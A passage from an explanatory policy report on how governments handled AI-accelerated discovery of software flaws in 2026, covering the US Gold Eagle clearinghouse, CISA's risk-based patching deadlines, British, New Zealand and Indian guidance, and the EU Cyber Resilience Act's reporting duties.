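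The White House does not appear to have announced any change to Gold Eagle as a result. The daily work can continue because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and the order gives the cyber director only a consulting role. But the temporary cyber director also heads US intelligence, which makes it harder to reassure companies that spies will not exploit their reports.

### Legal protection for companies that share flaws

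A company that reports a flaw in its own product creates evidence that it knew about the danger. If attackers use the flaw before a patch is ready, customers may sue and regulators may ask why the company did not act sooner. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, made this point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. He said the attack on the software company SolarWinds showed the risks of deciding when to share sensitive information, and he wanted stronger protection for companies that report voluntarily.

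The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that meets the law's conditions cannot be sued for sharing information about cyber threats. The shared information is exempt from public records requests, sharing it does not waive legal privilege, and companies can cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. The law also limits how regulators can use the information they receive. It does not excuse a company for selling unsafe software or ignoring a known flaw.

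Gold Eagle submissions may not always qualify. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that sending a report through a university-run platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. Companies could also use a separate government programme that protects information about critical infrastructure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that the terms for joining Gold Eagle could add contractual protection.

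The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, and the government has recently shown that it can act against them. The Record reported that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Claude Fable 5 models offline over security worries, then relaxed that restriction weeks later.

Independent researchers have weaker protection than companies. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. K&L Gates notes that any administration can change this policy and that it does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions. Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers illegally. That should not affect researchers who test their own copy of a program, but it gives anyone testing another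 organisation's live system good reason to get permission first.

### Congress and the 2015 law

At the launch, an official called on Congress to renew the 2015 law and said of Gold Eagle, "Without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged." The law had lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had since revived it with short extensions, some separated by further lapses.

Congress has not passed a long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. A temporary funding bill moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries asked lawmakers to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible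 committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would briefly extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

If the law lapsed, it would still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, so the main harm would be to discourage new reports. Extending the law for only short periods also makes participation harder to plan, because a company may spend months agreeing on procedures with its lawyers, and by then the protection may be about to expire.

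### Too few people to check and fix flaws

The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", but sorting reports doesn't produce patches. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argued that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws. Moussouris also doubted that the CERT Coordination Center could afford enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months.

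Ten analysts who each assessed three reports per working day would get through 150 a week. At that rate, they would need about 34 weeks to assess 5,087 reports, the number Anthropic had sent to maintainers by 2 November. If software first removed 30% as duplicates, the share that Akrites has seen, the analysts would still need about 24 weeks. Engineers would then have to write and test the patches.

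Moussouris still thought that a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings, removed duplicates and told everyone affected. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated, because organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at filtering them out. The Glasswing results partly support Lorenc. Most of the checked findings were real, but Claude often overrated their severity. Gold Eagle may therefore help more by ranking flaws than by confirming that they exist.

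The government has an advantage in ranking flaws because it knows which industries foreign states and criminals are attacking. It can also tell a power company how to reduce the danger when equipment cannot be patched, or publicise a fix for an old version of software that the original developers no longer support. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that sharing this kind of information could especially help local governments and other small operators.

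Gold Eagle is less likely to prevent duplicate scanning. Moussouris noted that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they want, and suggested that coordinating the government's own scans was a more realistic aim. Most people who find flaws will continue to report them directly to the software's maker or maintainers. Lorenc expected people to use the clearinghouse mainly when a flaw needs national coordination. That limit would be sensible with so few analysts, and it would reduce overlap with the private alliances.

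### A central store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris asked why attackers would hack more than a thousand projects and companies separately if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Akrites faces the same risk. In either case, the software makers might not know that anyone had stolen their secrets.

The danger is not entirely new, because VINCE has handled undisclosed flaws since 2020. SEI is also a federally funded research centre, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies. These rules reduce the risk that someone will misuse a company's information for commercial gain, but they do not protect it from hackers.

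Gold Eagle would be safer if it accepted only flaws that need national coordination, because an intruder would find fewer flaws. It could also store working exploits separately from ordinary case records, limit analysts to their assigned cases and delete a flaw's details once its patch is widely installed. The government has not said publicly which of these measures it uses.

### Whether the government may keep a flaw secret

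The NSA and the military can use an unpatched flaw to spy on foreign networks or disrupt them. They would eventually lose that ability if they reported the flaw to the software's maker, but keeping it secret would leave American users of the same software exposed.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends one or the other. Other agencies have five working days to respond. If they can't agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, decides by majority vote.

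The board weighs the risk of keeping a flaw secret against its value for intelligence, policing or military operations. The risk depends on how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. The board also considers the damage to American companies and foreign relations if the government's silence became known. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, though it allows agreements with partners to restrict disclosure. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret. In its first public count, the government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret.

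Neither the executive order nor the White House launch statement says whether flaws submitted to Gold Eagle go through this process. Companies have some reason for concern. The NSA advises on the clearinghouse and belongs to the Department of War, which sponsors SEI. K&L Gates notes that federally funded research centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors, which may conflict with submitters' expectations of confidentiality.

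But Gold Eagle would be a poor way to collect flaws for long-term use. The company that submits a flaw already knows about it and can tell the software's maker itself. Secret flaws also lose their value sooner now that others are more likely to rediscover them. The more realistic danger is that an agency uses a flaw, or delays disclosure, during the weeks before a patch. A public promise to send every valid submission to the maker within a few days would address much of this concern.

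### Foreign software makers

Many of the products and libraries used in American hospitals and power stations come from abroad. A foreign maker may hesitate to discuss an unpatched flaw on a platform with ties to the US military, and American legal protection may not help it at home. Chinese makers are also constrained by Chinese rules, which since September 2021 have required them to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar anyone from giving undisclosed details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

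Gold Eagle can still send a report to a foreign maker that hasn't joined, as coordinators have long done. The maker can patch the flaw without submitting others in return. If the maker doesn't respond, the clearinghouse can tell American operators how to isolate or replace the affected equipment, although a public warning may also alert attackers. The July guidance with British, Dutch and Japanese agencies suggests that a foreign maker could instead work with its own country's agency, which would pass on only what American users need to protect themselves.

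## Government instructions to patch faster: Britain, the United States and India

Gold Eagle can tell a hospital or a ministry which patch to install, but it cannot force anyone to install it. Organisations often take weeks to install patches, and in May and June 2026 three governments tried to speed this up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for far more updates. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, recommended dealing with some flaws within 12 hours, and CISA ordered US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

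### Britain's "patch wave"

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the British warning on 1 May in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). He begins with technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations choose short-term gains over resilient products. A company has technical debt if it keeps an unsupported server because a new one is expensive, as does a software maker that never rewrites old, fragile code.

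Whitehouse argues that skilled people using AI can now exploit this debt on a large scale, and expects a "forced correction" in all types of software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Software makers will have to fix many old flaws in a short time, and their customers will face a rush of updates, which Whitehouse calls a patch wave.

By autumn, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to the NCSC's head, Richard Horne (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Users' workload grows more slowly than the number of fixes, because an update with 200 fixes takes about as long to install as one with ten. It depends more on how many different products they run and how often each needs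 updating.

The NCSC advises organisations to find every system reachable from the internet. They should first patch equipment at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, then cloud services, and finally internal systems. If they can't update everything, they should prioritise internet-facing systems, followed by critical security systems. This order makes sense because an outside attacker usually has to break into an exposed system before reaching an internal one. Removing a system from the internet is better still, since it also protects against flaws that nobody has found.

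The NCSC also advises organisations to update by default, which means installing every update as soon as possible, and automatically where they can. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* notes that this includes embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. The NCSC particularly favours hot patching, which changes a program while it runs, avoiding a restart. Microsoft began turning hot patching on by default for eligible Windows devices in May 2026, according to NHS Digital (2026). Where automatic patching isn't available, managers have to accept some disruption from frequent updates.

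Earlier NCSC guidance suggested installing routine updates within five days for internet-facing services and within a week for operating systems and applications, The Stack reported. Under the May advice, organisations should patch faster when attackers are already using a flaw, especially in an exposed system.

Patching deadlines don't help when a system's maker has stopped issuing patches. The NCSC says organisations must bring such systems back into support or replace them. That will be expensive. In *Addressing UK's technical debt is only way to secure country's digital future*, Lay cites a government review estimating that 28% of central government systems were outdated, and says the share can reach 70% in parts of critical infrastructure. Lay works for Cisco, which sells replacement equipment, but the 28% estimate comes from the government. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)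 blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

### What makers can do

The NCSC asks software makers to reduce new flaws through memory safety and containment. Both would have helped with the image library in the earlier example, where a damaged image makes the program use the wrong amount of memory. In an older language such as C, the program may then write data outside the memory set aside for the image, which an attacker can use to take control. A memory-safe language checks each memory access and would normally stop the program instead. The user would see a failed image or a crash, but the attacker would not get into the phone.

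Containment limits the damage when a flaw remains. The phone could decode images in a separate process that has no access to messages or passwords, so an attacker who took over the decoder would need a second flaw to get further. Users can add containment themselves. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells remote browsing products, told Computer Weekly that companies could run web browsers on remote computers, so an attack on an unpatched browser would not reach the employee's own machine.

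These measures determine whether the patch wave ends. If AI mostly finds mistakes from past decades, the number of updates should fall once makers have fixed them, but it will stay high if makers keep adding similar mistakes to new code. Rewriting old code takes years, though, so memory safety will do little for the systems that organisations have to protect now.

### How far the British advice has moved

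The advice is voluntary for most organisations, but those that want a Cyber Essentials certificate, a government-backed sign of basic security, have to meet a 14-day patching limit. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) warned that some applicants' procedures would be inadequate for the expected number of patches.

The NCSC returned to the subject on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as reducing exposure to the internet and patching within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, though none of its advice is new.

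In Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse said that the advice to "patch faster" helps only up to a point, and that organisations need to expose less and design their systems better as people find zero-days more quickly.

The British government also uses AI to look for flaws. Its AI hackathons have found about 400, though it is unclear from that number how many were serious or have been fixed. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said that government teams were discovering flaws that would once have taken them weeks or months to find (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

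### New Zealand's guidance

New Zealand, which also has an agency called the NCSC, published two guides in June that recommend timely patching without specifying a number of days. The first, the New Zealand NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), adapts Australian advice for government agencies. It tells them they do not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected and should concentrate on existing security standards.

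The second, *Frontier AI* (2026) from New Zealand's NCSC, gives more attention than the British post to what happens when patching fails. It tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, because zero-day attacks are hard to prevent and AI leaves less time to install patches. It advises them to watch for suspicious behaviour on their networks and prepare a response. The difference is one of emphasis, since the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned in June that "breaches will occur" (New Zealand's NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*).

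The New Zealand guide also explains how organisations can safely use AI to search their own code for flaws. They should run the model in an isolated test environment with only the permissions it needs, and be aware that a hosted model may send their source code to its supplier. They also need a process for removing false alarms and fixing whole classes of flaws. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the British agency gives similar advice and wants both AI and people to verify the results.

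### The American deadlines

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after President Trump signed the order that created Gold Eagle. The directive replaced two older ones, one for internet-facing systems and one for flaws in the KEV catalog (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. CISA wants agencies to concentrate on the riskiest flaws and postpone the rest.

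The deadline for each flaw depends on the answers to four questions. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that also handles cases for Gold Eagle, defines the questions in its guide *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

- Is the affected system publicly exposed? It is if an outsider can reach it over a public network without logging in.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
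- Does the attack give total control of the software, or reveal all the information on the system? If not, its impact counts as partial.

The answers produce 16 combinations, which reduce to five deadlines:

| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | The flaw is in KEV and gives total control, and the system is exposed or the attack automatable |
| 3 days | The system is exposed and the attack automatable, and the flaw either is in KEV or gives total control, but not both |
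| 14 days | All other flaws in KEV, and flaws outside KEV on an exposed system if the attack is automatable or gives total control, but not both |
| 60 days | The flaw is outside KEV, and either the system is exposed but the attack is neither automatable nor total, or the attack is automatable but the system is not exposed |
| Next major upgrade | The flaw is outside KEV, the system is not exposed and the attack is not automatable |

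A CISA official gave a shorter rule, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association, under which a flaw with three or more of the four risk factors has a three-day deadline. The rule matches the full table but doesn't settle the other deadlines. For a flaw with only one factor, the deadline can be 14 days (a KEV listing), 60 days (exposure or automation) or no fixed date (total control).

Some secondary accounts are less reliable. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* uses a KEV flaw that gives attackers total control as its example of one that requires a patch within three days and a check for intruders. But the table allows 14 days for such a flaw if the system isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack, so an agency that relied on the article would sometimes patch sooner than required.

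### Two flaws in the table

In August 2026, CISA added several old flaws to the KEV catalog, and ComplianceHub contrasts two of them. A 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, which can let an attacker run code on the database server remotely, has a three-day deadline, according to ComplianceHub. It reports a two-week deadline for a 2015 flaw in a Linux library that manages user accounts, which is useful only to someone already inside the computer.

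Suppose an agency's database server is reachable from the internet, and the SQL Server flaw is on the KEV list and gives an attacker total control. With these three risk factors, the agency has three days to patch. It must also check whether someone broke in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder.

The Linux flaw is in KEV too, but an attacker can't automate the whole attack from outside. The agency has 14 days to fix it on an internal computer, whether the attacker gains partial or total control. But the agency has to assess exposure for each computer, so if the same library runs on a public web server and the flaw gives total control, the deadline falls to three days. An agency therefore has to know where each affected program runs to work out its deadlines.

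Unlike the old KEV directive, the new table can also set a short deadline before anyone has exploited a flaw. Agencies have three days to fix an unlisted flaw on an exposed system if attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. They have 60 days to fix the same flaw on an internal system, but if it is added to the KEV list, they have three days and must also check for intruders.

AI may make some of these answers outdated. An attack that once needed a skilled person at every step may become automatable when an AI agent can do the work. If CISA noticed the change and revised its answer, the deadline for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system would fall from 14 days to three.

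### Who must comply, and how ready they are

Federal law requires civilian agencies to follow the directive, which doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. The directive doesn't directly bind contractors either, but CISA told agencies to review the contracts of companies that run systems for them, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Inside Privacy reports that CISA urged everyone else to adopt similar policies.

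Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and must comply fully by 7 December 2026. They must label all their publicly exposed systems, let CISA scan them, and confirm their exposed internet addresses and domain names every three months. This may be harder than installing the patches, because forgotten servers are the most likely to miss updates.

It is unclear how many agencies are ready. Tenable, which sells software for finding and ranking flaws, expects organisations that still scan only periodically and rank flaws by severity score to fall significantly short. CISA also has limited power to make slow agencies act. Under the previous KEV directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

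The system also depends on CISA, which promises to answer every question for each CVE number except the one about exposure. At the rate of new CVE records between January and October 2026, that means about 300 flaws a day. In April, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. If CISA also falls behind, agencies will have to answer the questions themselves or wait, and a three-day deadline leaves little time to wait.

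### India's 12-hour target

India's deadlines are much shorter. On 25 May, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) recommended that organisations immediately contain any exploited flaw in their internet-facing and most important ("crown-jewel") systems. They should then patch it, reduce the danger another way or remove the exposure within 12 hours "where feasible". The table compares India's main targets with the American ones, treating a KEV listing as evidence that attackers have used a flaw.

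| Type of flaw | India | US civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited, on an internet-facing system | 12 hours where feasible | 3 or 14 days |
| Exploited, on an internal system | 1 day, unless other protections are in place and documented | 3 or 14 days |
| Critical but not known to be exploited, on an exposed system | 1 day | 3, 14 or 60 days |
| Critical but not known to be exploited, on an important internal system | 3 days | 60 days or the next major upgrade |

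CERT-In also recommends fixing other high-severity flaws within five days. This is much broader than CISA's instruction, since more than half of the new CVE records from July to October 2026 had a high or critical rating. An Indian organisation that followed the blueprint strictly would have to rush to fix many flaws that nobody will ever exploit. CERT-In softens this by telling organisations to consider how likely an attack is, using the KEV catalog and the same exploit prediction scores that Anthropic recommends.

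The 12-hour target is more realistic than it seems because an organisation can meet it without a patch. If staff on duty learn of an attack at nine on a Friday evening, they can disconnect the affected service or restrict access to it before nine the next morning, then install and test the patch later. Where no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, limiting access, filtering malicious requests, monitoring the system more closely or turning off the vulnerable feature. A hospital can disconnect an image archive, but it may not be able to disconnect its emergency records without harming patients.

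Lawyers disagree about which systems the 12-hour target covers. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) applies it to systems that are internet-facing or crown jewels, while an article on Mondaq by the law firm Khaitan & Co mentions only internet-facing ones. CERT-In's phrase "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" could also mean systems that are both. JSA's reading fits the target's purpose best, since attackers already inside a network will look for its most valuable systems.

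The deadlines are not binding. CERT-In calls them "indicative" and says organisations "are encouraged" to follow its recommendations according to their own risks. JSA also describes the blueprint as guidance rather than binding regulation. The blueprint does repeat one existing duty, which requires organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours. CERT-In imposed that duty in April 2022, in directions issued under its legal powers.

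CERT-In could use the same powers to make patching deadlines compulsory. Until then, organisations may still feel some pressure to follow the blueprint, because CERT-In recommends audits by firms it has approved, and an auditor or regulator could ask why an organisation fell far short of official advice. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, an article on an earlier CERT-In advisory, already describes preparing for AI incidents as a baseline compliance expectation.

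### How quickly attackers use a flaw

The case for short deadlines depends on how soon attacks follow publication, and the available figures measure different things. Mandiant's average time of attack for 2025 was seven days before the patch, but a few very early attacks can produce such an average even when most come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is seven days before the patch, yet fast patching could stop nine of the ten attacks.

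Lbath and colleagues found a median of two to five days between a flaw's publication and its KEV listing, and the first attack must have come before the listing. The median excludes flaws that CISA took more than 90 days to list, but it suggests that when attackers use a new flaw at all, they often do so within days.

Most flaws are never known to be exploited. More than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers in 2025, while the KEV catalog gained about 400, around 40 of which were zero-days when attackers first used them, according to NCSC figures in Digital Watch. The KEV additions equal about 1% of the new CVE numbers, but the true share of exploited flaws may be higher because some attacks go unnoticed, and some of the listed flaws date from earlier years. Even so, the figures support CISA's decision to demand fast patching for a small group of flaws instead of for every flaw with a high severity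 score. They also suggest that defenders had some chance to act before the first attack in about nine out of ten known cases.

At the start of November, officials told Martin that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. But by the end of the month, the NCSC was describing incidents in which AI agents tried to break into the internet-facing services of several organisations in quick succession. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that the agents exploited no new weaknesses and used only common tools, but worked quickly, persistently and cheaply. The NCSC's account doesn't show how common such attacks are, but it suggests that patching known flaws and exposing fewer systems would stop many of them.

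### How quickly organisations patch

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, a decline that Tenable also cites. The median time to fix a flaw was 43 days, but that figure presumably excludes the roughly three quarters of flaws that organisations did not fully fix, which would make patching look faster than it is.

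A typical repair would have to become about 14 times faster to meet CISA's three-day deadline, and 86 times faster to meet India's 12-hour target. According to NHS Digital, Belgium's cybersecurity centre had reported by 1 June 2026 that attackers were using one of the flaws Microsoft had patched about three weeks earlier. An organisation that took the typical 43 days to install the patch would have remained vulnerable for another three weeks.

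The delay may be partly due to old systems, staff shortages or suppliers that have not adapted the patch to their own products, so these figures don't show that organisations could patch everything faster if they tried. A short deadline can lead managers to give patching more money and attention, but it can also lead staff to close easy cases first. CISA reduces this risk by giving organisations more time to fix low-risk flaws. India's targets leave less room for this.

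### Flaws that enter the catalog late

CISA's shortest deadlines often depend on the KEV catalog, which can list a flaw years after its discovery. The SQL Server and Linux flaws were about seven and eleven years old when CISA added them. Attackers may have exploited them long before anyone reported the attacks. Until August, the new table would have let an agency leave the Linux flaw unpatched on an internal computer until the next major upgrade.

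That final category is the weakest part of the table because "next major upgrade" sets no deadline. If an agency never upgrades a system, it never has to fix the flaw unless CISA lists it, so unfixed flaws build up as technical debt. A flaw that looks harmless alone can also help an attacker who has already entered through another one, and CERT-In warns that AI can help attackers combine flaws this way. CISA could set a deadline for the upgrade, perhaps one or two years away.

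The table works better for new, exposed flaws. The PHP flaws of October would probably have received a three-day deadline as soon as the patch appeared, even without a KEV listing, because they let outsiders run code on public web servers. But attacks had begun before the patch and increased soon afterwards, so three days would have been slow for a busy website, which had reason to aim for something closer to India's 12-hour target.

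### When hurried patches do harm

A patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a defect in an update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Windows computers around the world, and the travel industry was among the worst affected (NCC Group (2024)). The update contained new data for a security program rather than a patch for a flaw, but an automatically installed patch could fail in the same way. The risk may grow if software makers use AI to write patches faster than they can test them.

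Testing reduces this risk but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £200,000. A day of testing can then save at most £2,000 on average. If attackers are already using the flaw and have a 2% chance of breaking in that day, at a cost of £2 million, the delay costs £40,000 on average, so the organisation should patch at once. If the flaw is on an internal system and the chance of a break-in is 1 in 100,000, the delay costs an average of £20 and testing is worthwhile. A single deadline for all flaws would be a mistake because the risk of waiting varies so much between them.

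Organisations can also install a patch in stages, as the British NCSC has long advised. A company with 1,000 servers might update ten, wait two hours, update another hundred and wait another four hours. If nothing breaks, it has half of a 12-hour deadline left for the other 890. This works only if the company has automated the installation and can quickly return to the old version. Small organisations without such systems are usually safer with their supplier's automatic updates, if the supplier releases them in stages.

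Updating by default also risks installing malicious code before anyone notices it. Attackers sometimes put such code into new versions of open-source packages, and New Zealand's NCSC notes that malware called Shai-Hulud has compromised major packages. It makes sense to install security fixes quickly once the project has confirmed them, but to wait a few days before accepting routine new versions.

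### Systems that cannot restart

Some equipment can't be patched on any of these timetables. A power station may stop its control computers only during planned maintenance. A hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to test a patch before installing it on a scanner, since an unapproved change could affect the images or the dose of radiation.

Operators can protect such equipment by making it hard to reach. New Zealand's guide prioritises removing industrial systems from the internet. CERT-In recommends separating them from office networks and, where appropriate, using data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. With a diode, a power station can send readings to its head office without giving an attacker there a way to send commands back. The separation also needs maintenance, because a supplier's remote connection or an engineer's laptop can create a new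 route in.

Many operators are not ready to rely on this kind of protection. In a New Zealand government document from February 2026, 80% of private-sector experts said their organisations lacked basic security for industrial systems, according to Insurance Business' *Months, not years away*. These organisations would probably benefit more from finding and closing unnecessary connections than from trying to patch every machine within days.

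The three governments' deadlines cannot speed up a patch that the manufacturer has not yet produced. An operator can isolate a vulnerable scanner for a few weeks, but the scanner may stay in use for ten years or more, and it depends on the manufacturer for security updates throughout that time. In Europe, manufacturers will have legal duties of their own.

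## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties on software makers

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will bar companies from selling software and connected devices in the EU unless they meet security requirements, which include fixing flaws for years after the sale. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product.

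### Products and makers covered

The Act covers hardware and software whose normal or foreseeable use includes connecting to a network or another device. Phones, browsers, routers and connected toys count. It also covers remote services that products need in order to work, such as the server that lets someone open a smart lock from their phone. It does not cover ordinary websites or products made only for defence. It also excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own EU rules.

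Foreign companies that sell in the EU have the same duties, and importers may not bring in products that don't meet the requirements. An app that costs nothing can also be covered if it counts as commercial, for example because users must hand over personal data that the company uses for other purposes.

### Duties during the support period

A product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The maker must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components. The list only has to cover components the maker uses directly, so it may omit an image library contained in one of them.

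After the sale, the maker must test the product regularly, fix flaws "without delay" and provide free security updates. It must also publish information about the flaws it has fixed, give outsiders an address for reporting new ones and follow a coordinated disclosure policy.

These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If people can be expected to use a router for eight years, the maker should support it for about eight. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each update must stay available for ten years or until the end of the support period, whichever is later.

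This should reduce one cause of the technical debt that worries Britain's NCSC, since fewer products will lose support while people still depend on them. It won't help with equipment that outlasts its support period. The Act only encourages makers to consider releasing the source code when support ends, so that others can produce patches.

The Act also sets no fixed deadline for patches. Makers must act without delay "in relation to the risks", which lets them repair the most dangerous flaws first but leaves authorities to judge whether a patch took too long. Makers may fix only the latest version if users can upgrade to it for free and without paying to adapt their other systems. Banks that cannot easily upgrade may dispute whether a supplier can rely on this exception.

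### Fines and starting dates

A maker that breaks these rules or fails to report an exploited flaw can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. A maker may also have to withdraw or recall the product, which could cost more than the fine.

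| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that test products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including security updates and support periods |

Fines probably begin in December 2027 too. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) points out that the article on penalties is not among the parts that apply early, though no authority has confirmed this reading. If it is right, the duty to report will apply for 15 months before anyone can fine makers under the Act for breaching it.

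Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from all the Act's duties except reporting, unless someone substantially modifies them later. If attackers use a flaw in a router sold in 2025, its maker must tell the authorities within a day, but the Act doesn't require a patch. This is a serious limitation because AI is finding many flaws in old products that people will go on using for years.

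### The reporting clock

The reporting deadline runs from when a maker becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. This definition is probably narrower than the one the US agency CISA uses for its KEV catalog, which also counts failed attacks. In the PHP case, Amazon recorded attempts before the patch but was unsure whether they had worked, and such evidence might not have been enough to trigger the Act's reporting deadline.

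Suppose the phone maker learns at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that attackers have used the flaw in the image library to break into its phones, and releases a patch on 12 March.

| Report | Legal deadline | In the example | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 | That attackers are using a flaw, and the EU countries where the product is on sale |
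| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | 26 March | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

Makers must use the same system to report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the update channel. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

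The maker files each report once, through a single reporting platform. The report goes simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the computer security response team of the country where the maker takes most of its security decisions. That team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, and gives the authorities that supervise products the information they need. The maker must separately warn affected users. If the maker is too slow, the national teams may warn them.

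The last deadline applies only once a fix or workaround is available, so a maker that never produces one never has to file a final report. The national team can ask for progress reports in the meantime, but until December 2027 the maker will often have no duty to fix the flaw.

### The first three months

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. It had published the web address only the day before, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, so companies could not rehearse on the live system. Three in ten companies were prepared, according to Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a statement by the German digital industry association on the eve of the deadline.

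The platform still lacked several features in mid-October, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It worked only in English, and companies could not connect their own software to it, so someone had to type in every report. Its 72-hour counter ran for 48 hours from the early warning. If a maker sent that warning two hours after learning of an attack, the platform would mark the next report overdue 50 hours after the maker learned of the attack, 22 hours before the legal deadline. If the platform fails, makers must file when it returns, but they can alert their national team directly in the meantime. ENISA upgraded the platform on 20 October, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

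On 1 December, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that the German government, in its first review, had found the reporting process running but problems with testing bodies and capacity. Testing bodies matter because products such as firewalls face stricter checks than most before they can go on sale. Germany had also not finished its own law to apply the Act. Seyfferth's *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (2026) described a draft that would make the national cybersecurity agency the supervisor and give it 141 posts.

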